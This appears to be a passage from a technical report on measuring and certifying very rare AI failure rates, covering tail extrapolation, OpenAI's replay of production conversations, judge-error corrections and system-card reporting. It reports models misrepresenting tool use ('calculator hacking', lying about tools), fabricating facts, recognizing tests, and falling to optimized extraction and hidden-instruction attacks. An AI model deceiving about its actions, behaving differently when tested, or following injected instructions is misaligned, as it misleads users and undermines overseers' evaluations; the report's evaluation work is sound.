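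| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest q among all deployment prompts | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts with q above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per prompt | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Fitting only the tail is clearly better, but the errors are much larger than ALE's. For the highest q, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86 percent for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72 percent and the 47-fold average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. They would account for more than half of the total error on a log scale, even if all the others were wrong by the full factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared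 with 72 percent for the bell curve.

The forecasts were more accurate when the behavior was more common. In one test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word. For deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, their forecasts of the highest q were off by an average factor of about 1.5. In another test, they asked whether some system prompt would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But a probability already close to 1 leaves little room for a large relative error, so these results are weaker evidence about failures at one in a million.

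None of the three forecasts directly answers the developer's question. A prompt that fails half the time adds only half a failure, on average, to the period's total if one user sends it once. The chance of at least one failure is closer, but it doesn't help when the developer will accept 100. A system at the tolerance T averages 100 failures in the period and one at T/10 averages 10, so both are almost certain to fail at least once. The developer would have to use the fitted tail to estimate p, the average of q over all prompts. The test prompts would also have to come from the same distribution as real traffic. Jones and colleagues assume this throughout, but attackers who adapt to the model would violate the assumption.

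### Too high by design, too low when a kind of prompt is missing

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the error in forecasts of the highest score into random noise in the top test scores, curvature in the tail, and the effect of a rare kind of prompt that the test missed.

The noise tends to make the forecast too high. To draw the line, the method treats the highest of M test scores as the score that one prompt in M + 1 exceeds. On a log scale, the top score is on average rarer than that, so the method places the top scores too close to the common ones and the line rises too fast. The way Jones and colleagues fit the line steepens it further. Even if the true tail is straight, a forecast for 100 times as many prompts as the test contained is, on average, as high as it should be for about 460 times as many. The bias grows as the method forecasts further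 beyond the test, which agrees with the overestimates that Jones and colleagues saw.

An earlier version of the work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes this bias as an error in the safer direction. The newer version is rightly more cautious, because the size of the bias depends on how many scores the tester fits, how far the forecast extends and what shape the tail has, so a developer can't treat it as a fixed safety margin. Placing the scores differently would remove the average bias, but not the noise. For a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that even the best forecast from the top ten scores could reduce the mean squared noise by only about half.

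Curvature makes the forecast too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. A kind of prompt missing from the test always makes it too low. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret. Most prompts are moderately difficult attempts to extract it, but 0.32 percent are attacks optimized against that particular model. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87 percent chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary attempts, and no method of extending their line can reveal the optimized attacks.

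A forecast would be wrong for the same reason if one prompt in a million failed every time and the others almost never did. A developer who tested 100,000 prompts would have a 90 percent chance of missing the bad kind, and if they missed it, the forecast would look very accurate.

Forecasts based on real prompts can also be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum used messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, using 44 prompts for each forecast. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were worst, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to predict. For some other measures on WildChat,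 such as the length of the reply, the forecasts were too high on average, so a developer can't assume which direction the error will go for a new kind of failure.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then fine-tune the model to reduce the difference between the forecast and the actual highest scores. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold, making the error itself about eight times smaller, and also made leaks much rarer. In an early attempt on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models replied to ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks, so the researchers don't count those results as evidence. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

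This training needs a deployment-sized set of prompts, and it can only straighten the tail for kinds of prompt in that set. It also optimizes the model against the measurement the developer plans to rely on. The score covers only the first token, so a model could lower its score by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling longer replies and found no leaks from the trained models, but a developer would need a similar independent check for every new score.

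### What a threefold error does to a decision

Both kinds of extrapolation are meant to give relative accuracy, which direct sampling can't provide for rare failures without a very large number of samples. ALE's estimates are usually within a factor of three, while forecasts across prompts are often off by a factor of ten or more. How much these errors affect the decision depends on how far the estimate is below T. The table shows the average number of serious failures in 100 million requests. The developer will accept up to 100 such failures.

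| True rate ÷ estimate | Estimate of T/2 | Estimate of T/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 17 | 3 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 150 | 30 |
| 8 (ALE on file loading, step 9) | 400 | 80 |
| 19 (average for Jones and colleagues' at-least-one-failure forecasts) | 950 | 190 |

If the estimate is T/2 and could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from T/6, which is comfortably safe, to 1.5T, which is unacceptable. If the estimate is T/10, the same error would put the true rate at no more than 0.3T, and the developer could deploy. Even the eightfold underestimate for file loading would leave the true rate below T. In general, an estimate that might be too low by a factor of f supports deployment only when it is at or below T/f. For a 19-fold error, that limit is about T/19.

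Justifying f is difficult. Getting 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three doesn't give 90 percent confidence that the next one will be. Even if the 41 targets were independent random draws from all the systems a developer might test, four misses would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 21 percent, by the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson bound. But many of the targets share a model, a task or a batch of answers, so they aren't independent, and none is as rare as T. The relevant miss rate may be lower, because only underestimates could lead the developer to approve a dangerous system, but the developer would still be relying on past performance in easier cases.

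An extrapolated estimate is more useful for planning a direct test, because the developer needs a guess at p to choose how many failures to allow. Suppose the estimate is T/10. The plan with 6.3 million trials and two allowed failures would pass a system at that rate 97 percent of the time. If the true rate is three times higher, at 0.3T, the chance of passing falls to 71 percent. The plan with 17.0 million trials and ten allowed failures would still pass such a system 98 percent of the time. A bad estimate can therefore waste trials or cause a good system to fail the test, but under either plan a system at T has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, however wrong the estimate was.

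## OpenAI's replay of production conversations

A direct test needs prompts that resemble real use, and a company with an earlier model in service already has them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replay recent conversations with a new model, forecast how often it will misbehave, and compare the forecasts with real traffic after release. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. It has five steps:

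1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment built to resemble production.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and record its rate as the forecast.
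5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the candidate's real traffic.

The older model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation, so the replay can't show how the conversation would have developed if the candidate had written them. In early trials, replaying several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Three preregistered hypotheses

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine are forms of misalignment or signs of it, such as inventing the results of a tool.

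For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and hypotheses. They filed the first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation, filed new forecasts on April 20, and looked at the outcomes the next day. They therefore made the final forecasts after the release but before seeing the outcomes.

The first hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates more accurately than assuming they would all stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The second was that it would be more accurate than estimates based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that earlier models handled badly. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so the researchers converted the results into ordinary rates by fitting a line for each kind of misbehavior to only three earlier models.

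| Simulation compared with | Forecasts of March 6 | Forecasts of April 20 | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model's rates | better for 11 of 20 kinds, p = 0.64 | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 |
| Challenging prompts | better for 7 of 9 kinds, p = 0.13 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Here p is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if neither method were better. The results didn't support the first hypothesis at any stage. The second looks better supported, but the researchers don't count it as confirmed because they corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. A coding mistake had weakened the challenging-prompts estimates, and a miscopied GPT-5.2 rate had favored the simulation in the first comparison.

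The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new kind of misalignment at a rate of 2.86 in 100,000 or more. This threshold assumes that the audit finds every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. Sharing a 5 percent error probability among ten kinds leaves 0.5 percent for each. A kind that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times, and 20 in 700,000 is 2.86 in 100,000.

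The audit found nothing new, which is consistent with the hypothesis. However, the evidence that the audit works is limited to one fairly common behavior, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later simulation showed that the audit would have found it before release.

### Half a failure as a floor

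Outside the hypothesis tests, Williams and colleagues measure the error between two rates by replacing each rate K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), then dividing the larger by the smaller. The table shows the effect of this smoothing when the simulation and the real sample each contain 200,000 replies.

| Failures in simulation | Failures in real traffic | Ratio without smoothing | Ratio with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
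| 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 2.00 |

Smoothing adds about s = 1/(2N) to both rates, or 2.5 in a million here. Let f be the forecast and r the rate later observed. If the forecast is too low, an error of at most a factor F means (r + s)/(f + s) ≤ F, which rearranges to

r − f ≤ (F − 1) · f + (F − 1) · s.

The first term on the right is a relative margin and the second is an absolute one. The relative margin is larger when the forecast is above s, and the absolute margin is larger when the forecast is below s. The measure therefore behaves like the mixed criterion, but adds the two margins instead of taking the larger.

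In the mixed criterion, however, the developer chooses the absolute margin to suit the tolerance T. Here the sample size determines the margin, which for 200,000 replies is 2.5 times the running example's tolerance of one in a million. A system that fails at twice the tolerated rate has a 45 percent chance of showing no failures in either sample, and it would then get a perfect score of 1, just like a system that never fails. Unequal samples can produce a bad score even when the results agree. No failures in 200,000 replays and none in 700,000 real replies give an error of 3.5.

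### Why the tests used likelihood

A ratio also ignores how much evidence lies behind it. Chance easily explains a rise from one failure to two but not a rise from 100 to 200, though both double the rate. The hypothesis tests therefore score each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. For K failures in N replies, the score is

−(K · ln f + (N − K) · ln(1 − f)) / N,

and lower is better. On average, the score is lowest when f is the true rate, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a number that they don't believe. It also needs no smoothing of the observed count, only a forecast above zero.

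This score has a side effect that matters for rare failures. If the real rate is r, a forecast of f scores worse than a perfect forecast by about

r · (f/r − 1 − ln(f/r)).

The part in brackets depends only on the relative error, but multiplying by r gives common misbehavior more weight. GPT-5.4 made factual claims that its reasoning marked as untrue in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies, and the forecast was 127.2. This 2.5-fold underestimate added 0.00105 to the score. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21 but added only 0.00073, because the behavior was rarer. A tenfold underestimate of a one-in-a-million failure would add 0.0000014.

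The first hypothesis test therefore mostly measures common misbehavior, and a few kinds of misbehavior determine its result. Leaving out only fabricated facts would make the average favor the simulation. Neither result provides much evidence about failures as rare as the developer's.

### How far off the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 releases. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The table shows six of them, as rates per 100,000 replies.

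| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

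The simulation detected the threefold rise in lying about tools, which no forecast based on the old rates could have done. But all five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to release a model. The largest miss was for calculator hacking. The forecast suggested a drop of about 85 percent from GPT-5.2's rate, but the behavior became three times as common. Over 100 million replies, that is 35,200 cases instead of the forecast 1,700.

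Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given about the same median error, with a worst error of about 5. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the old rates for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor on those kinds, and a developer doesn't know before release which ones they will be.

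The comparison with challenging prompts doesn't have this problem, because both methods can predict a change. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases with large changes, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

### An imperfect copy of production

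A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from production or because users send different conversations to the new model. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations are the same as in production, so any gap between this replay's rates and GPT-5.4's real rates must come from the environment or sampling noise. The gap between this replay and the replay of GPT-5.2's traffic shows the effect of the change in conversations.

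The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone made the forecast for calculator hacking too low by a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that served users, which they have since fixed.

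More replays can't remove this kind of error. If the environment makes a failure eight times rarer than in production, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that lower rate. In the running example, 3.0 million replays without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the simulated rate is below T, but the real rate could still be as high as 8T.

Changes in traffic had a smaller effect on the worst errors, but rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, so traffic may not explain all of the variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

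The environment is hardest to copy when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files and online services. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past responses and read-only access to online services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had them. Guessing would give 50 percent.

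That result shows that typical simulated sessions look real, but a one-in-a-million failure might depend on an unusual error message that the simulator never produces. The absence of that message would hardly affect the comparison.

Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1 percent of ordinary chat replays as tests, nearly the same as the 5.4 percent for real conversations. For every group of traditional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9 percent.

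### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with the private traffic. Using the replays to pick the better of two models was correct 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Individual forecast errors varied widely around the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, so they contain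 little of the long, tool-heavy work in which those failures occur. WildChat conversations still elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use.

### Later forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now publishes forecasts from this method in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the method as experimental and warns that its biases are sometimes significant. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared the simulated rates with those for GPT-5.5, so that any bias common to both would cancel out.

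This correction helps only sometimes in the GPT-5.4 data. The simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Scaling GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by the ratio of the simulated rates gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's real rate was 63.4, which is 1.17 times the forecast and 1.74 times the uncorrected simulated rate. For sexual content, the same correction increases the error from a factor of 1.20 to 1.35.

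When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median environment error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment, and several of the misalignment errors were too large to be noise. But the software had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real traffic. For that model, the method therefore lost its main advantage over other tests, which is that its forecasts can be checked. OpenAI did have one partial check for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted an increase in severe misbehavior in internal coding work, and monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size.

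OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a much larger difference than chance would explain. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Among tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement, though a model can recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning.

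### A tolerance below the detection limit

OpenAI states that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. That rate is five times the developer's tolerance. At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain one failure on average and none 37 percent of the time. A run with no failures would give an upper bound of 15 in a million, which is consistent with 1,500 serious failures in the period. Counting all 1.3 million conversations in the study wouldn't help, because they come from four different models.

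A replay of this size can still reject a bad system, because 200,000 replays have at least a 95 percent chance of revealing a failure if the true rate in the simulation is 15 in a million or more. Accepting a system takes more conversations. The plans for direct sampling apply unchanged, so the developer needs either 3.0 million replays with no failures or 31.4 million with at most 22. A service that handles 100 million requests in a period could supply these conversations if enough users allow it, but the developer would have to pay to generate and judge a new reply for each one.

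The environment is the harder problem. If real failures could be 21 times as common as simulated ones, as with calculator hacking, the simulated rate would have to be below T/21 to certify a real rate below T. Showing this takes about 63 million replays without a failure. That number assumes that the real rate is never more than 21 times the simulated one, and the study offers no evidence on this for failures near one in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, which is a form of importance sampling. This would reduce the number of replays, but it can miss kinds of failure that the developer didn't expect, and it doesn't correct for differences between the simulated and real environments.

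Real traffic after release has no environment error. If the judge is reliable, 3.0 million requests (3 percent of the period's traffic) without a failure would establish the bound for that traffic. But the developer would have to release the system first, and a system with a failure rate of 15T would cause about 45 serious failures in that many requests.

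## When the judge errs more often than the model fails

Every trial count so far assumes that the judge labels each answer correctly. At a failure rate of one in a million, a judge that is right 99.9 percent of the time makes about a thousand mistakes for every real failure.

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its detection rate, d, is the chance that it flags an answer that really is a failure. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it flags a good answer. Failures make up a share p of all answers and good answers make up 1 − p, so the share of answers that the judge flags is

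observed rate = d · p + f · (1 − p).

Suppose the failure rate p is 10⁻⁵, the judge detects a fraction d = 0.9 of failures, and it wrongly flags a fraction f = 0.001 of good answers. Ten million answers contain about 100 failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 good answers. The observed failure rate is therefore about 100 times the true rate, and about 99% of the flags are wrong. The table shows the same judge at other failure rates.

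| True rate p | Observed rate | Observed ÷ true | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.00999 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.00190 | 1.9 | 53% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00109 | 11 | 92% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00101 | 101 | 99.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00100 | 1,001 | 99.9% |

At one failure in a hundred, the misses and false alarms happen to cancel. As the true failure rate p falls below that, the observed rate levels off at the false-alarm rate f. More trials measure the observed rate more precisely, but they don't bring it closer to p.

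### Subtracting the false alarms

A developer who knew d and f exactly could solve the equation for p:

p = (observed rate − f) / (d − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. It removes the bias but not the noise that the false alarms add. With this judge, it takes about 54 billion trials to tell a system at the tolerance T from one at T/2 with a 5 percent chance of error each way, compared with 31.4 million with a perfect judge.

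In practice, the developer has to estimate f from answers that people have labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that with unlimited machine-labeled answers, the width of the confidence interval depends only on the human-labeled set. The developer's set would need about 54 billion good answers, whereas people could run the whole test without a judge by reading 31.4 million answers.

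Lee and colleagues also work out when a given number of human labels is better used to calibrate a judge than to measure the failure rate directly. If the judge errs equally often on good and bad answers, their condition implies that it helps only when its error rate is at least slightly below the failure rate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. None met the condition, even though the rates there are far higher than one in a million.

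An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, in April 2020 shows the problem at a much higher rate. Of 3,330 volunteers, 50 (1.5 percent) tested positive. The test had given 3 false positives on 371 samples known to be negative. At that false-alarm rate, about 27 of the 50 positives would be false. But 3 in 371 is consistent with a rate as high as 2.3 percent, enough to account for all 50. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) compared several confidence intervals for the prevalence in these data, and all but one included zero. With even fewer labels, the correction can give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one false-alarm rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

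Reusing one set of human labels for several models would save work, but a judge's error rates can depend on which model's answers it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured d − f for a judge on biology questions as 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, using shared labels ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Estimates of rare failure rates are far more sensitive to such shifts. If f rises from 0.0010 to 0.0011 between two models and the developer doesn't notice, the corrected failure rate rises by about 110 times T. OpenAI applied the same graders to its simulated and real traffic, so constant grading errors affect both measured rates alike, but the match between them is weak evidence of the true rate.

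### A pass mark that allows for the judge's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the correction into a test that certifies a model when its failure rate is below a tolerance. Their procedure has four steps:

1. People label a small random set of answers and find m₁ failures and m₀ good answers. The judge labels the same answers. The shares that it flags in the two groups are the estimates d̂ and f̂.
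2. The tester converts the tolerance into the flag rate expected from a system exactly at that tolerance: T′ = d̂ · T + f̂ · (1 − T).
3. The tester lowers T′ to allow for chance. At 95 percent confidence, the pass mark is T′ − 1.645 · √( T′(1 − T′)/n + T² · d̂(1 − d̂)/m₁ + (1 − T)² · f̂(1 − f̂)/m₀ ).
4. The judge labels a large set of n answers, and the system passes if the share it flags is below the pass mark.

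The three terms under the square root account for noise in the machine-labeled set, the estimated detection rate and the estimated false-alarm rate. Having fewer human labels lowers the pass mark, which makes the test harder to pass.

Feng and colleagues prove that an unacceptable system passes with probability at most 5 percent plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, 1/√m₁ and 1/√m₀. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, which overstates the result because the theorem gives no numerical bound on the remainder. With four human-labeled failures, for example, 1/√m₁ is 0.5. They acknowledge that their bell-curve approximations may lose precision when failures are rare or human-labeled sets are very small, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

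Their simulations used 100 human labels, 10,000 machine labels, a tolerance of 25 percent and failure rates from 1 to 50 percent. They also tested the method on two toxic-comment classifiers and on the safety of answers from the model Alpaca-7B. Unacceptable systems passed about as rarely as intended. The method passed more good systems than a test on the human labels alone when the judge was accurate, and fewer when it wasn't. A version given the exact values of d and f always did better, and Feng and colleagues call the difference the "Oracle Gap".

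A single unlucky set of human labels can still let a failing model pass. In one example, a hate-speech classifier was wrong 41 percent of the time and the tolerance was 30 percent. People labeled 25 tweets, and the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 that the classifier had got right, which raised T′ to 67 percent. In three other samples from the same data, the judge wrongly flagged between 0 and 16 percent of such tweets. The judge flagged 45 percent of the large set, which was below T′, so the classifier passed. Disease surveys have the same weakness. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which sets pass marks for tapeworm surveys, warns that overestimating a test's false alarms can lead officials to declare an infected region free of disease.

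### What happens as failures become rarer

The procedure already breaks down at its first step. At a failure rate of T, 100 random answers have only a one in 10,000 chance of including a failure, and without a failure the tester can't calculate d̂.

Suppose the developer measures d on failures from another source, people label 10,000 good answers, and the judge labels 100 million more. With f at 0.001, the judge should flag about 10 of the 10,000. The pass mark rises above the real flag rate only if the judge flags 17 or more, which has a probability of 2.7 percent. That is the chance of passing both for a system that never fails and for one that fails at ten times the tolerance. The test still meets its guarantee of passing few bad systems, but the result depends on chance variation in the human-labeled set and hardly at all on p.

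Feng and colleagues give a condition for their test to beat one that uses the human labels alone. For a judge with a detection rate of 0.9, the false-alarm rate must be below about 2 percent if the tolerance is 25 percent and the true failure rate is 10 percent, and below about 0.2 in a million if the tolerance is one in a million and the true rate is half that. If the true rate is less than a third of the tolerance, no false-alarm rate is low enough, because the human-labeled set contains too few failures to measure the detection rate. Collecting failures separately solves this last problem, but false alarms must still be rarer than failures.

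The developer needs to reduce the number of labels more than a thousandfold, and better statistics help only a little. Prediction-powered inference starts from the failure rate in the human-labeled set and uses the judge's labels to reduce its noise. It usually outperformed the new test in the experiments, but for a system at T, this judge's labels could reduce the variance by less than 0.1 percent. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict d and f to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, or 30 percent when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence.

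### Checking every flag by hand

A more practical remedy is to have people read every flagged answer and count only the failures they confirm. If they are always right, false alarms no longer matter. Misses still do, because nobody reads the answers that the judge lets through. Each trial now produces a confirmed failure with probability d · p, so the chance of finding none in n trials is (1 − d · p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper bound

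p ≤ 3/(n · d),

which is the rule of three divided by the detection rate.

Veterinarians use the same calculation to show that a country is free of a cattle disease. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches…*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that such surveys usually assume no false positives, because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out.

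The table shows what a run with no confirmed failures needs to establish a bound of one in a million, if the false-alarm rate is still 0.001.

| Detection rate | Trials needed | Flags to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 million | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 million | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 30 million | 30,000 |

People can manage to read 3,300 answers, but they can't label 54 billion. The plan that allows 22 failures also becomes practical. At a detection rate of 0.9, it requires running 34.9 million trials and reading about 35,000 flagged answers.

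But the readers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm one false alarm in a thousand, the run of 3.3 million trials will produce about three apparent failures, as many as a system with a failure rate at the tolerance would. If they wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real failures, the combined detection rate falls from 0.9 to 0.81. A second reader can quickly recheck the few confirmed cases, but finding wrongly dismissed failures requires rereading every flagged case.

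### Finding failures to test the judge on

The corrected bound depends on d, the judge's detection rate, and measuring d requires examples of the rare failure. If failures occur at rate T, people would have to read about 30 million random answers to find 30 failures. They can't use only the failures that the judge flagged, because its detection rate would then look perfect.

A judge that catches every failure in the human-labeled set may still miss others, so *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) keeps some uncertainty about the detection rate, d, even then. Catching 10 failures out of 10 shows with 95 percent confidence only that d is at least 0.74, and catching 30 out of 30 shows that it is at least 0.90. This uncertainty also uses up part of the error probability. If the developer splits the 5 percent equally between d and the failure count, catching 30 out of 30 shows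 only that d is at least 0.88, and a clean run needs 4.2 million trials.

Developers can write failures themselves or generate them with a less safe copy of the model, but the judge may detect these more easily than real ones. Similarly, in software testing, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) ran eight fuzzers, tools that search for bugs by feeding a program unusual inputs, on 16 programs. The fuzzers typically found inserted bugs sooner than bugs programmers had made by accident. The evidence from animal disease is mixed. According to *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, a blood test for this cattle disease detected 83 percent of infections in experiments but only 59 percent in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. In later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia, it detected 75 to 80 percent.

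An error in the detection rate d does less damage than an error in f. If the developer plans for a detection rate of 0.83 and it is actually 0.59, a clean run supports a bound of 1.4 in a million instead of 1.0, and more trials can lower the bound to 1.0. The problem is more serious when the judge rarely recognizes some kind of failure. Suppose it catches 95 percent of credential leaks but only 5 percent of deleted databases. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its detection rate is 50 percent. If three quarters of real failures are deletions, the true detection rate is 27.5 percent, and the bound should be 1.8 times as high. If all of them are deletions, it should be ten times as high.

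## What a deployment criterion should require

A deployment criterion is a rule for deciding from test results whether to release a model. The developer sets it before testing so that nobody can adjust the failure limit to fit the result. System cards are the natural place to show that a model has met the criterion, but developers often report rare failures in a form that is hard to compare with any limit.

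### How developers report rare failures

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two sets of safeguards. It reports rare failures as percentages, counts and zeros. The table adds a Clopper-Pearson upper bound to four of the results, treating the prompts, attempts or scenarios as independent.

| Test | Result in the card | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
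|---|---|---|
| Harmful election requests, in the chat app | 100% harmless answers (300 prompts) | 0.99% |
| The same requests, without the app's instructions | 99.67% harmless answers (± 0.66%) | 1.57% |
| Hidden malicious instructions, controlling a computer | 2 successful attacks in 2,800 | 0.22% |
| Hidden malicious instructions, in a browser with full safeguards | success in 0 of 110 scenarios | 2.7% |

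The 100 percent result has no margin of error, while the margin on the 99.67 percent result reaches past 100. Both are what the Wald formula would produce, since its interval has no width when a test finds no failures. A reader could easily take the result without a margin as certain, but 300 harmless answers are consistent with a failure rate of almost 1 percent, about 10,000 times the developer's tolerance T of one in a million. (These tests use unusually risky prompts, so their rates aren't forecasts for ordinary use.)

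The bound also depends on the unit counted. Each browser scenario had ten attempts, and counting 1,100 attempts instead of 110 scenarios would lower the bound to 0.27 percent. But when Anthropic switched the safeguards off, 29 attempts succeeded, all in 10 scenarios. If attempts were independent, those successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios, so counting attempts would make the bound much tighter than the data support.

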